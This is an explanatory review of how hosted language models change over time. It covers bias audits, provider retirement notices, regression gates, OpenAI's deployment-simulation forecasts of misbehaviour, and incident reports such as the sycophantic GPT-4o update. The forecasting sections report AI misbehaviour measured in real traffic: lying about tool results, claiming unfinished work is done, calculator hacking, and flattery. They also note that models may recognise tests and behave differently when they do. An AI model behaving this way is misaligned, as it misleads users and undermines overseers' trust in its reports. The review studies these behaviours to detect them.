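The evidence for this fall is weaker than the number of calls suggests. The fall is statistically significant if every call is treated as independent, but each founder name appears in 150 calls, and some names may get better offers than others for reasons specific to those names. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine effects, neither the fall nor any other single change was significant. A joint test of all nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), so the overall pattern had probably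 changed, but it is hard to say which effects changed.

The largest apparent change was the loss of a 0.30 premium for French names. In an exploratory analysis, the fall in the elite premium came almost entirely from founders who had studied in the United States, for whom it dropped from €29,269 to €17,629. It barely changed for founders who had studied at British or Chinese universities.

The prompts were byte-for-byte identical in both years, so they can't have caused the difference. But in 2025 Facchini's program didn't record which model the service reported. GPT-4.1 was a dated snapshot, which makes version drift the more natural explanation, though Facchini acknowledges that OpenAI could also have replaced the model behind the name. Between September and October 2026, GPT-4.1's elite premium rose only from 0.37 to 0.38, and no other effect changed detectably.

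The direction of the bias stayed mostly the same as models were replaced. The elite premium was positive in all 16 tests with the original pitch. In October 2026, Facchini ran six models on six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. The premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations and statistically significant in 33. The other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's successor model. Facchini claims that the premium is large and common enough to follow over time, but not that it is unfair.

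The gap between elite and other founders changed in size and form when a new model replaced the old one. At DeepSeek, the gap in the share who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who did receive money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds. When unfunded founders are counted as receiving nothing, the gap in the amount more than doubled, from €31,421 to €75,055.

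Mistral's figures show how the choice of measure can mislead in the other direction. The premium rose from d = 0.23 to 0.51, although in euros it fell from 24,084 to 19,691. The new model's offers varied much less, so their standard deviation dropped from about €106,000 to €39,000:

24,084 / 106,000 ≈ 0.23

19,691 / 39,000 ≈ 0.50

Founders from ordinary universities were slightly better off in monetary terms, but the bias appeared to have doubled on the standardised measure, so an audit should report both.

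Two models also appeared to change within five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the share of its answers that offered exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7% to 28.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved from 0.34 to 0.17. However, that premium had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September test, so Facchini treats the model as unstable, not as having drifted. Facchini repeated each test only once and can't rule out that Claude's change was also noise.

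### Tests that found little change

Studies that found little change are important for judging how common drift is, because large changes get more attention than stable results. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) repeated the same prompts a month later and detected a difference in 2 of 41 comparisons, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% level. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted by 29 percentage points in one condition when given exactly the same text again.

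*Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), which simulates negotiations between language models, compared batches from April and July 2026. The outcomes stayed stable, while finer measures of how the models reached them changed somewhat. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier project, ChatLog, which found that ChatGPT's performance on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. Facchini cites a study by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions.

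These studies compare a few dates, so they can't show what happened in between. Vasilyev tested five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026, through the web interfaces that ordinary users see. Each chatbot rated the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, and those of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5.

For the Claude models and Gemini, two ratings of the same presidential action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Ratings from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions each day. Waiting 25 days instead of one added 0.06 to 0.14 points. Drift over that period therefore changed the ratings about as much as reshuffling the list did, and much less than switching to another company's chatbot.

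Three abrupt changes stood out. Mistral's ratings changed when its interface did, in the middle of the month, and stayed different for the rest of the test. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings on five days in the week before the release of its successor, Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 normally gave January 2026 as the end of its training data, but on six days it gave August 2026, and its ratings changed on exactly those days.

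Testing on two dates would probably have missed the change in Sonnet 5. The six days fell between 18 and 24 September, so a test on a random day that month would have had a one-in-five chance of falling on one of them. A weekly test would have caught at most one, and a team might well have dismissed it as an outlier. Vasilyev also describes a study by Cen and colleagues (2025), who queried twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They too found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, some of which coincided with known updates while others remained unexplained.

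### Retirement notices and the expiry of audits

A team can prepare for a model's retirement if the provider announces it early enough. Facchini examined the documentation and contracts of six companies on 29 October 2026. The table shows how much notice the companies promise before retiring generally available models and what happened to the models in the experiment.

| Company | Notice promised | What happened |
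|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411, retired on 31 May 2026 |
| Google | None stated for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash, shut down on 1 June 2026 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026; the announcement date is unknown |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still active |

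OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, though Tursio also had only three months to replace GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI and Google promise even less notice for preview models, about two weeks.

None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, is in its documentation, not its commercial terms, and a provider can edit its documentation at any time. Facchini was the only human coder of the documents, with help from a language model, and notes that large customers may have negotiated better terms.

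These periods matter for audits because rules often let a result stand for a fixed time. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. An audit of a tool built on GPT-4.1, done on 14 September 2026, could therefore count for a full year even though the model would shut down after four months. The employer would then have no audit of the replacement model.

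Anthropic has said it will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, a year after its release. This covers a one-year audit period starting on the release date, but it guarantees only that the model will remain available. An auditor might want more than that, because Claude may have changed within five weeks.

### How well the remedies work

Snapshots are the remedy with the most evidence. They protect a customer from product drift until the retirement date, if the provider keeps its word, but not from version drift. According to Facchini, four of the six companies offer fixed versions. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions not to change the model itself, and even this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Facchini tested five models under the same names in September and October 2026 and found no clear change in three. None of the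 studies in this section ran an alias and a snapshot of the same model side by side, so they don't show how much change a snapshot prevents.

A company that runs a model with publicly available weights on its own computers avoids unannounced changes by the provider and decides when to retire the model. It can still cause version drift by changing its software or settings.

Facchini also wants every response to state which model produced it. This is partly in place. In the 2026 tests, the model name that each service returned always matched the one requested, even for Claude Fable 5.1, whose behaviour appeared to change. If reported truthfully, a model name can reveal that a model was replaced, but not that a safety filter was added. Detecting a new filter would also require a fingerprint of the server's configuration, which Facchini recommends for future studies but hasn't tested.

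**Regression suites** are fixed sets of prompts that a team runs before it adopts an update. Chishti and colleagues propose sorting the prompts by risk and setting a separate threshold for each group, so that better results in writing can't offset failures in billing code. In their example, a new version must pass more than 95% of the tests of complex database code, format every JSON output correctly and produce no security violations. If it misses any threshold, a *compatibility gate* blocks the update until someone reviews it.

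Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed stable across models, but structured outputs often broke. For example, one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. This suggests that separate groups can reveal problems that an average would hide. The trial, which they describe as exploratory, doesn't show that a gate prevents failures in a live product.

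They also saw Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If a model passes a test 80% of the time, it will pass one day and fail the next in 16% of cases without any change. Similarly, a model that passes a test 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of passing five times in a row, so a gate that requires five passes would often block a model identical to the current one. A better check is to run the old and new models through the same suite several times and compare their pass rates.

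A gate also works only if the team can reject a new model before users get it. When a provider announces a successor and keeps the old snapshot available for three months, the team has time to run the suite, look for negative flips and rewrite its prompts, as Tursio did. If the provider changes a model without notice, users already have the new behaviour by the time the suite runs, and the team can use the results only to decide whether to switch to a backup model, if it has one.

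**Re-audits after a change** are still only a proposal. Facchini suggests that a retirement notice, redirect or changed fingerprint should automatically require a new audit. In the cases above, this rule would have caught Google's redirect and the retired models, which all appeared in public documents. It would not have caught the shift in GPT-4.1, which no provider document explains, or Sonnet 5's six unusual days. A team would also need a small routine test, such as the daily run that Badagi and colleagues recommend, and could run the full audit only when that test or an announcement indicates a change.

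Facchini's other proposal is to audit many models for the same property instead of certifying one. The experiment gives this some support, because all four models favoured elite universities in 2025 and so did their successors. But the 2025 results were not enough to predict the size of the later premium, or that DeepSeek's would move from the amount to the decision. The approach also depends on all the models sharing the bias, and Facchini chose the elite premium partly because they did.

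These comparisons all require good records from the earlier date. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) could compare two releases of xAI's model Grok only because its author had kept the test scripts and the conversations. If refusals count as a neutral 5, the two releases have similar average scores, 5.10 and 4.72, but the saved conversations show marked changes in the answers that took a position and in the kinds of users who received them.

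Raw records also help researchers catch faults in the test itself. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, every call in one batch of GPT-5.2 negotiations returned an error, and the program filled in default actions. The batch would have shown the same outcome in 15 out of 15 negotiations, which could have been mistaken for a real result. The researchers found the fault by checking where each action had come from, then discarded the batch and ran it again.

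## Forecasts made before a release and checked after it

A customer who tests a hosted model can detect a change only after the provider has made it. The provider can forecast changes before release because it has both the unreleased model and users' conversations with the current one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used both to forecast how often OpenAI's next model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates after release. They call this method *deployment simulation*.

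### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
3. Let the candidate model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of known ones.
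5. Have a language model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. If it finds hate speech in 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
6. After the release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. They tracked 20 categories of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The results describe ordinary consumer chat, because the sample excluded business accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

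The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, after the release, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the April forecasts.

### The stationarity assumption as a forecast

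The rate of a given misbehaviour depends on the same three things as the share of acceptable outputs. If h is a conversation up to the user's latest message, then

r = Σ_h p(h) · Σ_y π(y | h) · m(h, y)

where m is 1 if the grader finds the misbehaviour in reply y and 0 otherwise. The rate after a release depends on the new model π and on the conversations p that people have with it. Deployment simulation uses the new π with the old p. Importance weighting does the reverse, updating p while keeping the old answers.

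The simplest forecast is that rates will stay the same. If hate speech occurred in 18 of every 100,000 replies from the old model, the forecast for the new one is also 18 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues call this the *previous-rate baseline*, and it is the stationarity assumption written as a forecast. It requires no simulation, so a provider has little reason to use a more complicated method that can't beat it.

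Both forecasts use the same grader, so m is fixed. Neither can anticipate a change in what users or OpenAI regard as misbehaviour.

### Results for GPT-5.4

Simulation predicted the rate after release more closely than the previous rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table shows some of the results as cases per 100,000 replies. The first column of figures is also the previous-rate forecast.

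| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

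The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, a change the baseline could not predict. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose.

For the registered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. If f is the forecast rate and q the observed rate, the score per reply is

−[q · ln f + (1 − q) · ln(1 − f)]

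and lower is better. Common behaviours affect this score much more than rare ones, so a few categories largely decided the result. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. Without lying about tools, its deficit would have been about two and a half times as large.

The registered data also misstated GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look much worse than it was. With this error, the April forecasts had p = 0.20. The researchers corrected it after seeing the outcomes, although the correction made their own method look worse. The original March forecasts had p = 0.64, so no version showed a significant advantage.

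On other measures, the simulation has little or no advantage over the baseline of previous rates. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the baseline. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both, while the largest error is a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the baseline.

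### Categories that changed

Williams and colleagues argue that a forecast matters most when a rate changes substantially. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

The design of this comparison favours the simulation. The baseline's error equals the size of the change, so the error must be a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and less than that in the second. A team also does not know before a release which categories will fall into which group.

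Another option is to look at the categories for which the simulation forecasts a change by a factor of at least 1.5. Eight categories in the published rates for GPT-5.4 meet this threshold, and the simulation was closer to the actual rate than the baseline in only four of them. For harassment, for example, the simulation forecast a fall of about a third, from GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 63.4.

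Part of the problem is that this compares a simulated rate with a real one. When the researchers also simulated GPT-5.2, its harassment rate was 37.6, almost the same as the rate in the other simulation. Comparing two simulations cancels any error that affects both equally, and the researchers used this comparison to forecast whether a rate would rise or fall.

The work's best-known result is that the simulation got 92% of these directions right, compared with 54% for *Challenging Prompts*, a test that OpenAI builds from difficult conversations its existing models did not yet handle well. The comparison covers only disallowed content whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. There were 13 such cases over three releases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got seven. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives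 the 92% in its summary without this restriction.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, for which every model scored 0% unsafe, so the test gave no direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably the better guide to direction, but the headline figures overstate its advantage.

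It also forecast the GPT-5.4 rates themselves better than Challenging Prompts did, in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Here too the researchers corrected an error after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful simulation

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations from its own deployment. Writing r(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for the real rate:

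r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)]

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right compares real and simulated replies to conversations from the same deployment, so it measures how unfaithful the simulation is. The second uses the same model and simulation on new and old conversations, so it measures the effect of the change in conversations.

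The factors can partly cancel. Suppose the simulation detects only half of the real cases, a factor of 2, and the behaviour is 40% less common in the new conversations, a factor of 0.6. The forecast is then off by a factor of only 1.2, although each error alone is considerably larger.

For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mostly from the simulation. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that a few months of changing requests, which violate the stationarity assumption, caused much less error than the flaws in the simulation did.

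The clearest case is calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers suspect that their largest errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they have since fixed.

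The same example is a reason to be cautious about the factor of 2.5, because the researchers had to measure the effect of changed conversations inside the faulty simulation. If that simulation rarely triggers calculator hacking, it may also miss an increase that the new conversations would cause in real use.

A provider can check the simulation before a release by running the current model on its own recent conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, reports that this check was off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be explained by chance.

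### Changes between releases

Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next, even though a model's weights are normally fixed between releases. For the most changeable quarter of categories, the change between deployments was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

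This doesn't show that users' requests caused the variation within a deployment. OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's system prompt and made other adjustments during that time, which the researchers name as a confound. These changes affect π in the formula, not p. Chance probably contributes too. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, there would be about 14,000 a week, and a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

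On its own, the finding suggests using only the latest conversations. The researchers had used a longer period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but they now think recent data might have been better. This window-length trade-off is particularly difficult for rare misbehaviours because a short window contains so few of them.

### A test with much older conversations

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models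 would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its real-world rate, although the models originally used in those conversations predate the behaviour. This match is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two to three years old and come from a different group of users. It suggests that many common failures depend more on the model than on the exact mix of requests.

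The forecasts were much worse where use had changed most. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as closely connected to agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. However, the same article reports that forecasts were off by an average factor of only 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, six of which are the agentic ones. The two figures can't be the same type of average, and a few extreme misses probably account for much of the 37. It still makes sense that errors were larger in the agentic categories, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

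An outside auditor would also have difficulty grading misaligned behaviour, because the grader normally reads the model's private reasoning, which companies don't publish. In tests by Williams and colleagues, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for these categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Simulating agents

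An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its next step depends on files, websites and programs that may have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the forecast is supposed to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

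They tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. To measure realism, they showed a language model a real and a simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. A rate of 50% would mean that the model could not tell them apart. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information and 49.5% when the simulator had all of the extra information. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra in later tests of this kind, so the near-perfect result did not fully carry over to newer models.

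Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently, so that the test measures a different π from the one users get. The simulation does well for ordinary chat. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional safety and ability tests. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

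Agents are more likely to suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated Codex tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulation covered 54,218 tasks, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the test, although a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

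### What old conversations can't contain

The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do. All four deployments were chat models from one series, each released within a few months of the last. If a new model could run a user's computer for hours, the old conversations would contain hardly any requests for such work, and replaying more of those conversations would not help.

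For example, suppose that familiar requests lead to misbehaviour in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and that a new feature attracts a tenth of all requests, with a rate of 200. The real rate is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38

but the forecast is still 20, even if the simulation is perfect. ChatGPT's image requests jumped in just this way in spring 2025, after the product gained better image generation. A staged rollout to a small share of users would supply some of the missing conversations before everybody has the feature.

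The method also simulates only one reply per conversation. The earlier replies come from the old model, and no user responds to the new one. If a model flatters its users slightly more with every message and they respond by confiding in it, a single reply may look harmless. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That may be true for average rates, but simulating a single reply may still miss problems that build up over a long conversation.

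OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this with importance weights, but that requires knowing which conversations are risky.

A similar limit applies to forecasts about new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their search of 700,000 real conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the search would detect any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. Even if that is true, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could produce almost 3,000 cases of a new behaviour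 each day without exceeding the predicted rate.

The main evidence that the search works is calculator hacking, the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

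### Later forecasts and outside checks

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, predicting in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 overall, with a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content and a similar decrease in bad responses about mental health. The simulation showed no calculator hacking. Because an earlier forecast was off by a factor of 21, this result is rather weak evidence that the behavior will be absent in use until someone checks it against real conversations.

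A later forecast, based on the simulation of Codex tasks, was that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI roughly checked this by monitoring its employees' actual use, where it saw increases "of similar magnitude". However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast was not based only on requests made to the old model.

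The forecasts for GPT-5.5 were never fairly checked. OpenAI explains that it had changed the simulation so much since making them that the real rates were no longer comparable with its estimates. The alignment section of the Astra card, published in September, doesn't report the outcomes of the July forecasts for ChatGPT either. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only release with a full set of registered forecasts and published outcomes.

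No other AI developer appears to have published a comparable test on its own traffic, and outside groups can't repeat this one because the conversations are private. OpenAI's researchers chose the categories, ran the models and used another OpenAI model to grade the replies. The public registration limits how far they could adjust the analysis to suit the results, and they reported the unfavourable main result and their own errors. But registration can't show whether the grader consistently misses some kind of misbehaviour, since the same error would affect both the forecast and the outcome and make them agree. Sheahan and Carroll also ran WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies, but they had real rates only for OpenAI's models.

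A provider could make such forecasts easier to check by keeping the old grader and simulation usable until the provider has scored the release they were meant to predict. It could also publish the previous rates beside each forecast, so that readers can see whether the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change.

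## Incident reports from model providers

Repeated tests can show that a hosted model has changed, but outsiders can seldom tell which training signal, server or instruction the provider altered. Providers sometimes publish this information in incident reports after something has gone wrong. These reports are the best available evidence of how faults get past pre-release checks.

### An update that flattered users

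On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o, then the default model, to ChatGPT users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it gave pleasing answers even when these were bad for users. It encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' doubts and anger. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) describes a Reddit user's example in which ChatGPT called a joke business idea genius and reportedly recommended investing $30,000 in it.

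OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of why the April update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added newer data, changes to memory, and a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

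An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a balanced answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If the main signal has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the balanced answer's lead is

0.2w − 0.3(1 − w)

which is positive only if w is above 0.6. If w starts at 0.75, a change that lowers it by 0.1 does no harm. Two such changes lower it to 0.55, and training begins to favour flattery.

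OpenAI's tests on stored prompts generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

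The A/B test used current requests from current users, so outdated data can't explain the failure. The test failed because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped cause the flattery. People may like a flattering answer when they read it and regret it a month later. A larger A/B test would have measured their immediate reactions more precisely, but not their later regret. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

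Requests had also changed. OpenAI acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, so the same degree of flattery could do more harm.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Because OpenAI still had the old model, it could undo the update before working out which training change was responsible.

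OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI had promised a more proactive model but hadn't mentioned the new reward signal.

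Automated monitoring caught a different problem soon afterwards. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because the monitoring had found an increase in content flags. OpenAI was already counting these flags, but a fault that nobody counts can last much longer, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates.

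After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noticed but didn't find this especially alarming. The habit grew with later models, and the small, abrupt shifts at each release together looked like gradual drift. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and training had also spread the habit to answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

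### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can also get worse without any new training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and early September 2025. The faults changed π, and with it the output distribution, without a new model release.

**Misrouted requests.** From 5 August, Anthropic's routing system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others.

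On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPUs, which are AI chips made by Google. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The last fault was harder to find. To write each token, Claude calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens, discards the least likely and picks at random from the rest. The calculation runs across many chips, and parts of it used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. As a result, that token was sometimes discarded. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast approximate method for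 finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and a trial on a small group. It says these missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

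The first fault would have been hard to see in an average anyway. Suppose 88% of normal answers are acceptable but only 77.5% of misrouted ones are. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of acceptable answers falls by less than a tenth of a point, and Anthropic would have to grade about 600,000 answers for that fall to be twice the standard error. With 16% misrouted, about 1,500 would be enough. As with a staged rollout, it would need far fewer if it could grade the answers from the wrong servers separately. A test that ran only on correctly configured servers would miss the fault, however many prompts it used.

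Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation and opened an investigation only late in the month. It reversed the configuration error on 2 September and began to deploy the routing fix on 4 September, though this didn't reach every platform until 18 September. It rolled back the third change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Anthropic told users about two of the faults on 9 September on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and published the full account on 17 September.

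Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. ChatGPT automatically moved old conversations to the closest version of GPT-5. Developers could keep using GPT-4o through the API.

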